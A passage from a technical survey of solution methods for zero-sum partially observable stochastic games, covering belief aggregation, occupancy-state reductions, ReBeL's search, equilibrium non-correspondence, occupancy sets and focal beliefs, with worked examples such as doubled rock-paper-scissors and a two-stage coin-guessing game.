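The uninformed player instead carries a vector α of guaranteed payoffs, one for each state. At every stage it looks for action probabilities π and a new vector αₐₒ for each action and observation such that, for every state s and every opposing action a′,

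Σₐ π(a) [ R(s, a, a′) + γ Σ over s′ and o of P(s′, o | s, a, a′) αₐₒ(s′) ] ≥ α(s).

It then draws an action a, sees o, and keeps αₐₒ as its new guarantee. This guarantee plays the same role as the limits in De Meyer's dual game, but the inequality is reversed because the uninformed player is now maximising. Finding the vectors takes almost no extra computation, since the lines that make up the algorithm's lower bound on V are already lists of guaranteed payoffs by state. The paper proves that the two extracted policies together form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

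### Grouping nearby beliefs

The search slows down sharply as the number of states grows. *Scalable Solutions to Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games Through Belief Aggregation* (Hammar and Alpcan, 2026) proposes replacing the continuous space of beliefs with a finite set of representatives. In the simplest version, the nearest representative replaces each belief that arises during play. The result is an ordinary stochastic game with finitely many visible states, which Shapley's recursion from the first section can solve. The value at any other belief is then the value of its representative.

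Let ε be the largest amount by which the true value varies among beliefs that share a representative. Hammar and Alpcan prove that the error is at most ε/(1 − γ) at every belief, and that the error goes to zero as an evenly spaced grid of representatives becomes finer. With their discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 100 times ε, so a variation of 0.1 among beliefs that share a representative allows an error of up to 10. In a two-state test, the actual error was well below the bound, though the gap narrowed as the grid became finer.

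They compared the method with heuristic search on small versions of three games, measuring how long each took to bring the error down to 10:

| Game | Belief aggregation | Heuristic search |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a network intrusion | 7 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Pursuit and evasion | 35 seconds | 154 seconds |
| Patrolling | 56 seconds | 322 seconds |

Given enough time, heuristic search ended up slightly more accurate.

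Aggregation can also handle a game that is far too large for heuristic search, if the modeller knows which beliefs to use as representatives. In the largest test, an operator defends a network of 500 components and sees only noisy security alerts, while the attacker knows how many components it has compromised. That number is the state, so there are 501 states. Even a grid that allowed only probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1 would need 125,751 representatives. Hammar and Alpcan used 100, all of which assign probability only to the states with zero or one compromised component, because most of the uncertainty is between those two states. The method reached low estimated exploitability sooner than neural fictitious self-play, a reinforcement learning method in which each player learns to respond to the other's average past behaviour.

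The error bound applies to the value and doesn't guarantee that the operator's strategy is safe. For the large game, Hammar and Alpcan took both players' strategies from the one-stage problems at the representative beliefs. An operator who plays this way relies on a belief that the attacker can make wrong by departing from the computed strategy. Hammar and Alpcan estimated the resulting loss by training an opponent to exploit each strategy, but a trained opponent may miss the best attack. To get a guarantee, the operator would have to keep track of a vector of promised payoffs, which has 501 entries in this game.

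## Why can a game over occupancy states give the right value and the wrong strategies?

When both players have private information, neither can play the role of the fully informed player in the previous section. Researchers have therefore reused the planner's state from team problems and let two opposing players choose the decision rules. The resulting game has the same value as the original, but some of its equilibria contain strategies that lose badly in the original.

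### Two games without secrets

*On Bellman's Optimality Principle for zs-POSGs* (Buffet, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2020) defines a zero-sum occupancy Markov game, whose state is the occupancy state ξ. At each stage, player 1 chooses a decision rule d¹ to maximise the total reward, and player 2 chooses d² to minimise it. The next occupancy state and the expected reward follow from ξ and the two rules as they do for a team, except that the rules now give probabilities of actions, because a player with an opponent may need to randomise. The rules are public once chosen, so both players always know ξ. Wiggers and co-authors had proposed a similar game in 2016, also with public rules, according to *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022).

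Poker researchers use a similar game over public belief states. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) explain it in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* with a card game in which two players each privately hold one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, the players can't see their own cards, but a referee can. On each turn, a player announces the probability of each action for each card they might hold, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities for their actual card. Everyone hears the announcement and sees the action, so they can update the probability of each card by Bayes' rule. The state is the public record and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. A move is 156 probabilities, three for each card.

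The modified game has no private information, so a program can search it much as AlphaZero searches positions in chess or Go. Brown and colleagues built such a program, ReBeL, which learns by playing against itself. At each public belief state, it solves a small game covering only the next few moves, and a neural network estimates the values of the positions where the small game stops. The solution becomes training data for the network, and play continues from one of those positions.

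### Why the value survives

Let Vₜ(ξ) be the value of the rest of the game from occupancy state ξ at stage t. It satisfies

Vₜ(ξ) = max over d¹ of min over d² of [ R(ξ, d¹, d²) + γ Vₜ₊₁(ξ′) ],

where ξ′ is the next occupancy state. Delage and colleagues prove this without assuming that either player knows ξ.

The proof depends on changing the order of maximisation and minimisation. Let e¹ and e² be the players' policies after stage t. In the original game, player 1's guarantee comes from choosing d¹ and e¹ together, against the worst possible d² and e²:

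max over d¹, max over e¹, min over d², min over e².

For any fixed d¹, the minimax theorem allows the maximum over e¹ to move to the end:

max over d¹, min over d², min over e², max over e¹.

By the same theorem, the last two operations give the value of the game that starts from ξ′. Replacing them with Vₜ₊₁(ξ′) gives the recursion.

The minimax theorem requires an expected payoff that is linear in each player's choice. The expected payoff isn't linear in a policy that randomises at every stage, because it contains products of probabilities from different stages. Delage and colleagues therefore let each player draw a complete deterministic policy at random before play, which makes the expected payoff linear in the probabilities of the draw. Players who forget nothing can achieve the same results with either kind of randomisation.

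Sokota and colleagues give a shorter argument for the game over public belief states. A player can follow an equilibrium policy from the original game regardless of what the opponent announces, and the opponent then gains nothing from the extra information. Each player can therefore guarantee at least as much as in the original game, so the value is the same.

Brown and colleagues illustrate the recursion with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double if either player chooses scissors. Player 1 chooses first, and player 2 then chooses without seeing that choice. Player 1's payoffs are:

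| Player 2's choice | Player 1 chooses rock | Player 1 chooses paper | Player 1 chooses scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Paper | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Scissors | 2 | −2 | 0 |

In the only equilibrium, each player chooses rock and paper with probability 0.4 each and scissors with probability 0.2. A program that searched this game like chess would assign an equilibrium value of 0 to the position after each of player 1's three choices. These equal values would give no basis for choosing the equilibrium probabilities over any others.

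The occupancy state supplies the missing information. If player 1 uses probabilities r, p and s for rock, paper and scissors, the second stage is worth

V₂(r, p, s) = min(p − 2s, 2s − r, 2r − 2p),

with one term for each of player 2's choices. At (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), all three terms are 0. At any other probabilities, at least one term is negative. If player 1 chooses all three equally often, for instance, player 2 can choose rock and win 1/3 on average. Maximising V₂ therefore gives the correct value and player 1's correct rule.

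### The reply that only the reduced game permits

Player 2's rule is still undetermined. Against (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), every choice averages 0, so "always scissors" is a best reply. In the original game, a player who always chooses scissors loses 2 to an opponent who chooses rock.

The reduced game permits this reply because player 2 sees player 1's rule before responding. Player 2's policy can prescribe scissors after (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and a best reply after every other rule. If player 1 switches to "always rock", player 2 sees the switch and plays paper, so player 1 loses 1. Neither player can gain by deviating, so the two policies form an equilibrium. In the original game, player 2 would not see the switch and would keep choosing scissors.

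Sokota and colleagues call this the non-correspondence problem. To translate an equilibrium of the reduced game, they follow it from the start and record the rule each player uses at each public belief state reached. The record includes "always scissors" but omits what player 2 would have done after a different announcement. They prove that the first rule always belongs to some equilibrium of the original game, so the problem arises in later rules.

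Breaking ties in one player's favour doesn't help, because every reply to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) gives both players 0. Bob faced the same difficulty in the game with states −1 and +1, where his belief didn't determine how to mix his actions.

Sokota and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the reduced game may correspond to a pair of policies that is as exploitable as the rules of the original game allow (Proposition 4.1). Their proof uses another version of matching pennies. Red first decides secretly whether to rig the game. Blue then either opts out, so that both players get 0, or picks heads or tails. Red also picks a side, without seeing blue's. If blue plays and the game is rigged, red wins 1. If the game is fair, blue wins 1 when the sides match and red wins 1 when they differ.

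The reduced game has an equilibrium in which red keeps the game fair, blue tosses a fair coin and red always shows heads. Red gains nothing by rigging the game, because blue's policy is to opt out if red announces that it will. Blue gains nothing by favouring heads, because red's policy is then to switch sides. Both threats are lost when the policies are translated back to the original game. There, red can win every time against blue's translated strategy by secretly rigging the game, and blue can win every time against red's by always showing heads.

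### Are the two games strategically identical?

Brown et al. call the card game and its refereed version "strategically identical". Garrido-Merchán repeats the phrase and adds that an equilibrium of the reduced game induces an equilibrium of the original. In a table caption, he makes the stronger claim that the reduction maps solutions one-to-one. Sokota et al. and Escudie et al. deny that the equilibria correspond.

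They do not disagree about the minimax value, only about equilibria:

| Claim | Is it true? | In doubled rock-paper-scissors |
|---|---|---|
| The two games have the same value. | Yes | Both are worth 0. |
| Every original equilibrium gives a reduced equilibrium. | Yes, if both players ignore announcements | Both players use (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). |
| Every reduced equilibrium gives an original equilibrium. | No | Player 2 may always choose scissors. |

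Brown and colleagues' claim assumes that the players' policies are common knowledge. If this means that players learn whatever policy their opponent adopts, including a deviation, then the two games are the same, but neither is the ordinary card game. Brown and colleagues define a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game in the usual way, which requires the other player's policy to stay fixed when one player deviates. Under that definition, the claim holds for values but not for equilibria, and Garrido-Merchán's statements about equilibria are false.

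The error does not undermine ReBeL. Later in the same paper, Brown and colleagues use doubled rock-paper-scissors to show that a naive search fails when the opponent's policy is unknown, and their guarantee for actual play depends on a different procedure.

A similar problem arose with the occupancy Markov game. Buffet and colleagues proposed solving the current stage and then appending an equilibrium of the remaining game. In doubled rock-paper-scissors, this could append "always scissors" to player 1's correct rule for the current stage. They claim in their abstract to find an approximate Nash equilibrium, but their convergence theorem covers only the value.

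Two years later, Delage and colleagues, who include four of the five earlier authors, dropped the assumption that rules are public and kept the original history-dependent policies. Their version has the same equilibria as the original game by definition, so the objection of Escudie and colleagues does not apply to the definition. It does apply to a solver that takes an equilibrium from each stage separately, because nobody in the original game can observe ξ. Delage and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing "locally consistent" strategies, which are optimal from the current stage onwards, from "globally consistent" strategies, which are part of an equilibrium of the whole game.

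### Rewarding randomness

One way to rule out "always scissors" is to change the objective so that only one reply is best. Sokota and colleagues add a small bonus to each player's payoff, equal to α times the entropy of the player's action probabilities. Entropy is largest when all actions are equally likely. The modified game has exactly one equilibrium from every public belief state onwards. They prove that the equilibrium of the reduced game then translates into the equilibrium of the original game with the same bonus.

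The proof works forward from the first move. The first rule of the reduced equilibrium belongs to an equilibrium of the original game, and with the bonus, the original game has only one equilibrium. The rest of that equilibrium must also be an equilibrium of the game that follows. That game also has only one equilibrium, so a solver that computes it separately can't choose the wrong one.

In doubled rock-paper-scissors with α = 0.1, both players choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities of about 0.413, 0.386 and 0.201. These probabilities are slightly wrong for the original game, but an opponent who exploits the error gains only about 0.017 on average. Sokota and colleagues prove that the exploitability is at most α × T × log k, where T is the number of moves and k is the number of actions available at each move. The bound here is 0.1 × 2 × log 3, or about 0.22.

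Escudie and colleagues object that the resulting strategies may be highly exploitable and that nothing guarantees an exact equilibrium. Both points are correct for a fixed bonus, but the bound guarantees that exploitability approaches zero as α does. In practice, α may have to be very small. In a game with 100 moves and ten actions at each, guaranteeing an exploitability of at most 0.01 requires an α of about 0.00004. Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria with so little regularisation may be hard to compute in large games.

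In a test on doubled rock-paper-scissors without a bonus, the solver's exploitability approached zero in the reduced game but remained high in the original. With a fixed bonus, exploitability in the original game settled at a lower level, still above zero. It reached zero when the bonus was gradually reduced during the computation.

### Keeping a record of strategies

Delage and colleagues leave the payoffs unchanged and store complete strategies along with values. Whenever their heuristic search algorithm evaluates an occupancy state, it saves a policy for the rest of the game and a list of bounds on what the opponent could earn against that policy, one for each of the opponent's possible histories. These lists resemble the vectors of guaranteed payoffs that the uninformed player tracked in the previous section.

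Suppose the algorithm has saved three policies for player 2 in doubled rock-paper-scissors: always rock, always paper and always scissors. Their lists are the three rows of the payoff table. When the algorithm returns to the start of the game, it looks for the mixture of saved policies that minimises player 1's best payoff. Always scissors on its own would allow player 1 to earn 2. Drawing rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 reduces every entry to 0:

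- Against rock, the average is 0.4 × 0 − 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.
- Against paper, it is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.
- Against scissors, it is −0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.

This mixture is player 2's equilibrium strategy. The calculation finds it by accounting for all of player 1's possible choices, whereas a best reply to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) is computed against that rule alone.

In a longer game, the algorithm repeats this step at every stage, which produces a tree of random draws. At each stage, a player draws a saved rule, applies it and moves on to the next set of probabilities. Delage and colleagues prove that if the upper and lower bounds on the value of the whole game differ by at most ε, the saved strategies form an approximate equilibrium in which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating.

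The occupancy state and its value are not enough to recover a strategy, so the algorithm must also keep the saved policies and their lists. Escudie and colleagues call this ad hoc bookkeeping. They prefer to change the state, using one occupancy set for each player, so that a policy over the new states can be played directly.

### Searching safely during play

The other repairs compute a strategy before the game starts, but poker programs often have to improve one during play. They begin with a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and then solve the remaining part, called a subgame, in more detail. The simplest method assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint or some other computed policy so far. Researchers call this unsafe because an opponent who has done something else may be able to exploit the new strategy.

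Brown and colleagues show how a tiny error can matter. Suppose a search in doubled rock-paper-scissors gives player 1 probabilities of 0.4001 for rock, 0.3999 for paper and 0.2 for scissors. Always choosing paper is a best reply for player 2, with an average gain of 0.0001. But if player 1 expects paper, player 1 can choose scissors and win 2.

ReBeL avoids this by randomising which policies it assumes the players are using. Its search repeatedly adjusts both players' policies, and the average policy over all iterations approaches an equilibrium, although the policy at any one iteration may not. During play, ReBeL picks an iteration at random and assumes that both players are using the policies from that iteration. Its policy from that iteration may always choose rock, but this does no harm if ReBeL picks such iterations 40% of the time and makes the other choices with the right frequencies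 too. An opponent who knows the algorithm still doesn't know which iteration it picked. Brown and colleagues prove that this produces an approximate equilibrium if the value network is accurate enough.

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim by an average of 0.165 big blinds per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 0.069. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. Beating one opponent doesn't show that a strategy is hard to exploit, so the tests on small versions of the bluffing game Liar's Dice are more informative. ReBeL's exploitability in those tests was at most 0.024 with its main search method.

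The guarantee also restricts how the program can play. Sokota and colleagues note that ReBeL must follow the policy from its search until the end of the part of the game it searched, and can't search again after each move. It must also use the same number of iterations in play as in training. Brown and colleagues note that the network's input grows with the number of private histories consistent with the public record. This makes the method impractical for games such as Recon Chess, in which the players have very little common knowledge.

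An older approach modifies the subgame to let the opponent choose how it got there. In a "resolving gadget", the opponent can enter the subgame with any private history it might have, or leave and receive what it could have earned against the blueprint with that history. A new strategy that never gives the opponent a reason to enter is no more exploitable than the blueprint, but this guarantee is weak when the blueprint is poor.

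*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows how weak it can be, using a version of matching pennies. Player 2 secretly picks heads or tails. Player 1 then picks a side or forfeits, earning 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −1 for forfeiting. Player 1 can guarantee an average of 0.5 by choosing a side with a fair coin toss. Player 1's blueprint strategy forfeits half the time and otherwise picks heads, which guarantees an average of only −0.5.

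| Player 1's strategy | Average against heads | Average against tails | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Heads 75%, tails 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Heads 50%, tails 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three strategies are equilibria of the resolving gadget, because none of them gives player 2 a reason to enter the subgame. A solver could therefore return the blueprint unchanged, even though forfeiting is always a mistake. The second strategy is the only equilibrium of the stricter max-margin gadget, which maximises the smallest improvement over the blueprint. This strategy improves on the blueprint by 0.75 in both columns but still isn't the best strategy for the whole game. Kubíček and colleagues thus disprove the widespread belief that max-margin gadgets are always better.

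Their remedy makes the opponent enter the subgame with at least a small probability for every private history, so player 1 has to play sensibly there and can't forfeit. The refinement still permits strategies other than the fair coin. If player 2 is equally likely to enter with heads or tails, even "always heads" qualifies, and its exploitability is 0.5. In tests on standard benchmark games, the refined solutions consistently had lower exploitability than ordinary equilibria of the same gadgets, in some cases by more than half. With resolving gadgets, the gains were similar to those from unsafe search, but the strategy could never be more exploitable than the blueprint.

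## Which state restores the equilibrium strategies of a zero-sum game?

A game over occupancy states can produce bad strategies because it lets a player's policy react to rules that the player cannot see. Escudie and colleagues prevent this by giving each player its own state, which changes only when that player chooses a rule. The occupancy state stays in the model, but neither player bases its choices on it.

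### A guessing game with two secrets

A two-stage version of matching pennies shows the difference. At the first stage, each player secretly places a coin heads or tails up. At the second, each guesses the other's coin. A correct guess of heads wins 1 from the other player, a correct guess of tails wins 2, and there is no discounting. This amounts to two copies of the hidden-coin game from the first section, with each player hiding the coin in one copy and guessing in the other.

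Let p be the probability that player 1 places heads, and r the probability that player 2 does. If player 1 knew r, its best guess would win m(r) = max(r, 2 − 2r) on average. Player 2's best guess would likewise win m(p). From the occupancy state with these probabilities, the second stage is therefore worth

V(p, r) = m(r) − m(p)

to player 1. The function m is smallest at 2/3, where it equals 2/3. Both players should therefore place heads with probability 2/3, and the game is worth 0.

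When r = 2/3, heads and tails are equally good guesses for player 1. A solver that uses only this occupancy state might therefore have player 1 always guess tails. Player 2 could then place heads every time. Player 1 would never guess correctly, and player 2 would still win 2/3 on average with its own guess.

### Two sets that meet in one state

Player 1's occupancy set X¹ contains every occupancy state that could have resulted from player 1's past rules, whatever player 2 did. When player 1 chooses a new rule d¹, the next set T¹(X¹, d¹) contains every occupancy state that can follow from a member of X¹ when player 1 uses d¹ and player 2 uses any rule. Player 2's set X² is defined and updated the same way, with the roles swapped.

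Suppose player 1 has placed heads with probability 2/3. Its occupancy set then has one member for each value of r from 0 to 1. Three of them are:

| r | Both heads | Only player 1 has heads | Only player 2 has heads | Both tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

On a square with horizontal axis p and vertical axis r, this set is the vertical line at p = 2/3. If player 2 has also placed heads with probability 2/3, its set is the horizontal line at r = 2/3. The lines cross at one point, the actual occupancy state.

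The two sets always have exactly one member in common, the actual occupancy state, which is in both because the players' actual rules produced it. Suppose they also share some state ξ′. Since ξ′ is in X¹, player 1's actual rules can produce it together with some rules for player 2, which may not be the actual ones. Since ξ′ is in X², player 2's actual rules can produce it together with some rules for player 1.

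Take any pair of histories (h¹, h²) that occurs with positive probability in ξ′. Write d¹ and d² for the actual rules at that stage, and c¹ and c² for the alternatives. An occupancy state records how often each pair of actions follows each pair of histories, so the two descriptions of ξ′ must agree:

d¹(a¹ | h¹) × c²(a² | h²) = c¹(a¹ | h¹) × d²(a² | h²).

Summing both sides over a² gives d¹(a¹ | h¹) = c¹(a¹ | h¹), and summing over a¹ gives c²(a² | h²) = d²(a² | h²). The alternative rules therefore match the actual rules at every history that ξ′ reaches. Repeating the argument stage by stage from the first shows that ξ′ is the actual occupancy state.

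A summary that left out the actions would not have this property. If the state recorded only the probability that the coins match, each player's set would be the interval from 1/3 to 2/3, and intersecting the sets would not identify the actual probability, 5/9.

Escudie and colleagues call the resulting model a transition-independent stochastic game, because the evolution of each player's part of the state does not depend on the other player's rules. The reward still depends on both players. It equals R(ξ, d¹, d²), where ξ is the occupancy state that both sets contain.

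### Planning against the worst opponent

Each player can now plan alone. Let g(ξ) be the expected discounted reward that player 1 has accumulated by the time the game reaches ξ. The histories in ξ contain enough information to calculate it. Let U¹(X¹) be the highest total that player 1 can guarantee when its set is X¹. After the last stage,

U¹(X¹) = min over ξ in X¹ of g(ξ),

and at every earlier stage,

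U¹(X¹) = max over d¹ of U¹(T¹(X¹, d¹)).

Player 2's recursion swaps the maximum and the minimum. Dibangoye and colleagues build similar sets for a leader who does not know how a follower will respond. They call g the "value-so-far".

The recursion contains no rewards before the end because the worst case must be taken against a single opponent strategy for the whole game. Suppose player 2 hides a single coin, and player 1 calls heads at one stage and tails at the next, earning 1 for each correct call. Exactly one call is correct, so player 1 always earns a total of 1. Adding the worst cases for the two stages would instead give 0, because either call could be wrong.

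In the guessing game, suppose player 1 places heads with probability p and guesses heads with probability q. Player 2 can hold player 1's winnings from guessing to q by always placing heads, or to 2 − 2q by always placing tails. It can also win m(p) with its own guess. Player 1's guarantee is therefore

min(q, 2 − 2q) − m(p),

which is largest at p = q = 2/3. The recursion yields a complete strategy that player 1 can follow, and its guarantee of 0 equals the value of the game.

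### Linking the sets to the central value

The recursion over sets is hard to use directly, since each set contains infinitely many occupancy states. The central max-min recursion from the previous section gives the value Vₜ(ξ) of one occupancy state at a time. Escudie and colleagues attribute it to an "uninformed planner", who knows both players' past rules but sees no observations. They prove that its values determine the guarantees of both players:

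U¹(X¹) = min over ξ in X¹ of [ g(ξ) + γᵗ Vₜ(ξ) ]

U²(X²) = max over ξ in X² of [ g(ξ) + γᵗ Vₜ(ξ) ].

To derive the equation for player 1, let e¹ and e² be the players' policies from stage t onwards, and let J(ξ, e¹, e²) be the expected reward they earn from ξ. By definition,

U¹(X¹) = max over e¹, min over ξ in X¹, min over e² of [ g(ξ) + γᵗ J(ξ, e¹, e²) ].

Choosing ξ from X¹ amounts to choosing player 2's past rules, so the two minima together choose player 2's whole policy. The right-hand side is therefore the value of a zero-sum game in which player 1 chooses the rest of its policy and player 2 chooses a complete one. With policies drawn at random as in the previous section, the minimax theorem allows the maximum to move to the end:

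U¹(X¹) = min over ξ in X¹, min over e², max over e¹ of [ g(ξ) + γᵗ J(ξ, e¹, e²) ].

The accumulated reward g(ξ) does not depend on e¹ or e², so it can move outside the last two operations. By a second use of the minimax theorem, the remaining expression, the minimum over e² of the maximum over e¹ of J, equals Vₜ(ξ), which gives the equation. Before the first stage, both sets contain only the initial distribution and no reward has accumulated, so both players' guarantees equal the value of the game.

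The equation gives the value of the current set but does not tell player 1 what to do there. If p = 2/3, the worst member of player 1's set is the one with r = 2/3, where m(r) is smallest. Every guess is a best reply to that member, including "always tails". To choose a rule, player 1 has to apply the equation to the set that would come next, which means solving

max over d¹ of min over ξ in X¹ and d² of [ g(ξ) + γᵗ R(ξ, d¹, d²) + γᵗ⁺¹ Vₜ₊₁(ξ′) ],

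where ξ′ is the next occupancy state. Here player 1 commits to a single rule before the minimum considers all of player 2's possible pasts. With p = 2/3, some of player 1's options in the guessing game are:

| Player 1's guess | Expected total if r = 2/3 | Worst value of r | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 0 | 0 | −2/3 |
| Always tails | 0 | 1 | −2/3 |
| Heads with probability 1/2 | 0 | 1 | −1/6 |
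| Heads with probability 2/3 | 0 | All equally bad | 0 |

The central recursion sees only the second column, in which all four guesses look equally good.

### The losslessness theorem

Theorem 1 of Escudie and colleagues states that the new game is a lossless reduction of the original. A policy in the new game assigns a decision rule to each of a player's occupancy sets. Starting from the initial distribution, the policy gives a rule, the rule determines the next set, and this repeats until the game ends. The result is an ordinary list of rules that the player can follow in the original game.

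Value is preserved because the lists generate the same occupancy states in both games and R gives the expected reward at each one, so the total expected rewards are equal.

Equilibria of the new game correspond to equilibria of the original game because each deviation in the original has a matching deviation in the new game. For example, if player 1 deviates from an equilibrium by always placing heads, the matching deviation moves player 1's vertical line from p = 2/3 to p = 1. Player 2's horizontal line doesn't move, so player 2 keeps using the same rules, as in the original game. A deviation that is profitable in one game is therefore profitable in the other. In the game over occupancy states, by contrast, the same deviation would move the shared state from (2/3, 2/3) to (1, 2/3), and player 2's policy could respond to the change.

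The same argument shows that equilibria of the original game correspond to equilibria of the new game. The correspondence is not one-to-one, because policies that differ only at sets they never reach lead to the same play. The proof therefore establishes the weaker of the paper's two versions of this test.

In the proof, information compatibility holds because both games allow the same decision rules and the new states give a player no new information, since it can compute its own occupancy set from the rules it chose.

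### How much do the sets compress?

A list of a player's own past rules already passes the three tests, and an occupancy set is little more than such a list in another form. As with single occupancy states, two lists lead to the same set only if all their differences are at histories the player has already ruled out. Escudie and colleagues nevertheless describe their result as the first lossless reduction for this class of games.

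In the earlier four-stage example, if every sequence of observations can occur, each player has 32,768 occupancy sets, one for each list of deterministic rules. If players can randomise, there are infinitely many.

Because an equation links the sets to V, a solver can compute just one function of the occupancy state and use it for both players and all their sets. In the guessing game, V(p, r) = m(r) − m(p) takes only a few straight lines to describe, and player 1's guarantee of 2/3 − m(p) for every possible p follows directly from it.

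If player 1's past rules are fixed, Bayes' rule determines what each of player 2's histories implies about the state and player 1's history, so player 2's past rules affect only how likely each of its histories is. Escudie and colleagues credit Wiggers and co-authors with proving that V is convex in these probabilities. In the guessing game, the only such probability is r, and m(r) is convex. Because V is convex, a search for the worst member of player 1's set can't get stuck at a point that is worst only among its neighbours.

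To describe V in more detail, Escudie and colleagues introduce planners who know progressively more:

| Planner | What it knows | Its state |
|---|---|---|
| Focal | One player's past rules | That player's occupancy set |
| Uninformed | Both players' past rules | The occupancy state |
| Informed | Both players' past rules and the public observations | The distribution over the hidden state and private histories, given the public observations |
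| Marginal | All of this and one player's private history | The distribution over the hidden state and the other player's history |

"Conditional" would be a better name for the marginal planner, since its state is a conditional distribution. Only the focal planner's policy is meant to be played. The others help calculate V by splitting it into smaller pieces. The informed planner can treat each public record separately and average the results. Once player 1's continuation is fixed, the marginal planner can find player 2's best reply separately for each of player 2's private histories. In the guessing game, if player 1 guesses heads with probability q, player 1 wins q on average when player 2 holds heads and 2 − 2q when player 2 holds tails. V weights these two numbers by r and 1 − r.

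*An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* computes V differently but still extracts policies from the sets, which it calls occupancy families. Within each stage, its planner chooses player 1's rule first and player 2's second. Player 2 would gain an unfair advantage if its policy could depend on that order, so each player's family still changes only with that player's rules. The paper proves that this version is also lossless.

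### Replacing the sets with focal beliefs

*Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (October 2026), by three of the same four authors, argues that occupancy sets lack "a tractable value representation" and replaces them with focal beliefs. The construction starts from the marginal planner's state. For each history the opponent might have, it takes the distribution over the hidden state and the focal player's history, given the focal player's past rules. A focal belief assigns a probability to each of these distributions.

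Suppose player 1 is the focal player in the guessing game and has placed heads with probability 2/3. The hidden state consists of the two coins and has two possible distributions, one if player 2 has placed heads and one if it has placed tails. The focal belief gives these distributions probabilities r and 1 − r. The occupancy set was the whole line of possible values of r, and the focal belief is a single point on it.

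For a fixed policy of the focal player, the guaranteed payoff from a focal belief is a weighted average of the payoffs from the distributions that belief covers. The best guarantee over all policies is therefore a maximum of linear functions, as in problems with a single decision maker.

However, the focal belief depends on the opponent's past rules, so the focal player can't calculate it during play. The paper calls the opponent in this model a "virtual player". This player acts on distributions that depend on the focal player's past rules, which a real opponent could not observe. Its policy may therefore react to secret deviations and need not correspond to any policy the real opponent could follow. The model thus fails the tests of equilibrium correspondence and information compatibility, and the paper acknowledges that it "is not a strict lossless reduction".

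The focal player chooses from the same decision rules as in the original game, so it can carry out any policy the method produces. A fixed policy of the focal player also has the same worst-case payoff in both games. Although the virtual opponent knows more, an opponent who already chooses the worst reply to a fixed policy gains nothing from observing that policy during play. In the guessing game, "always tails" still guarantees a total of −2/3 when evaluated from the start.

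However, choosing a rule at a single focal belief brings back the old difficulty, because "always tails" is again as good as any other guess at r = 2/3. An appendix to the paper suggests that solving a game stage by stage fails when the players take turns but works when they move simultaneously. The guessing game is a counterexample to the second claim, because both players move at both stages and the stage-by-stage solution can still be exploited.

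To address this, the algorithm solves a focal belief game for each player and averages each new rule into that player's current policy instead of adopting it outright. The new rule is to guess heads if r is slightly above 2/3 and tails if it is slightly below. Mixing these two rules in the right proportion gives a policy that guesses heads with probability 2/3. The paper proves that the policies converge to the set of Nash equilibria with probability 1, provided that the algorithm solves each local problem exactly, explores enough of the game and shrinks its steps at a suitable rate. A solver that stops early has no such guarantee, but it can still measure how exploitable its current policy is by computing the policy's worst-case payoff from the start of the game.

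## How does a leader-follower game become a Markov decision process?

In a zero-sum game, a player can plan for the worst-case opponent. In a general-sum game this is too pessimistic, because the opponent has its own goals and may have no reason to harm the player. The player has to predict which response the opponent would prefer.

In a leader-follower game, the follower knows the leader's policy when it chooses its response. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Vorobeychik and Singh, 2012) gives the example of a single boat that patrols five targets around Newark Bay and New York Harbor. The attacker sees where the boat is and knows the probabilities of its next moves, so the defender has to choose those probabilities with the attacker's response in mind.

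### The leader's problem

In the games of Dibangoye and colleagues, players see the state but not each other's actions, so a player's history consists of the states so far and its own past actions. The leader may randomise, but the follower doesn't need to, because every fixed leader policy has a deterministic best response.

Let v_L(π, φ) and v_F(π, φ) be the expected total rewards of the leader and the follower when the leader uses policy π and the follower uses policy φ. Let BR(π) be the set of follower policies that maximise v_F against π. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader's policy achieves

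max over π of max over φ in BR(π) of v_L(π, φ).

The inner maximum breaks the follower's ties in the leader's favour.

### Why working backwards fails

In the centipede game from the first section, each player has up to two turns, and the payoffs depend on who takes first:

| Who takes | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, at its first turn | 1 | 0 |
| Follower, at its first turn | 0 | 2 |
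| Leader, at its second turn | 3 | 1 |
| Follower, at its second turn | 2 | 4 |

Under backward induction, the leader takes immediately and earns 1. If it did not, the follower would take at its first turn, because it expects the leader to prefer 3 to 2 at the next turn.

As mentioned in the first section, Dibangoye and colleagues prove (Proposition 2.1) that re-optimising a single stage can fail even with the follower's correct long-run values. The procedure considers only rules that leave the follower's value at that stage unchanged. Their proof starts from the policy of taking at both turns. Continuing at the second turn would lower the leader's payoff by 1 and raise the follower's value from 1 to 4, so the procedure rejects it. Continuing at the first turn would reduce the leader's payoff from 1 to 0. The procedure therefore leaves the policy as it is, even though changing both rules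 together, by committing to continue at both turns, would give the leader 2.

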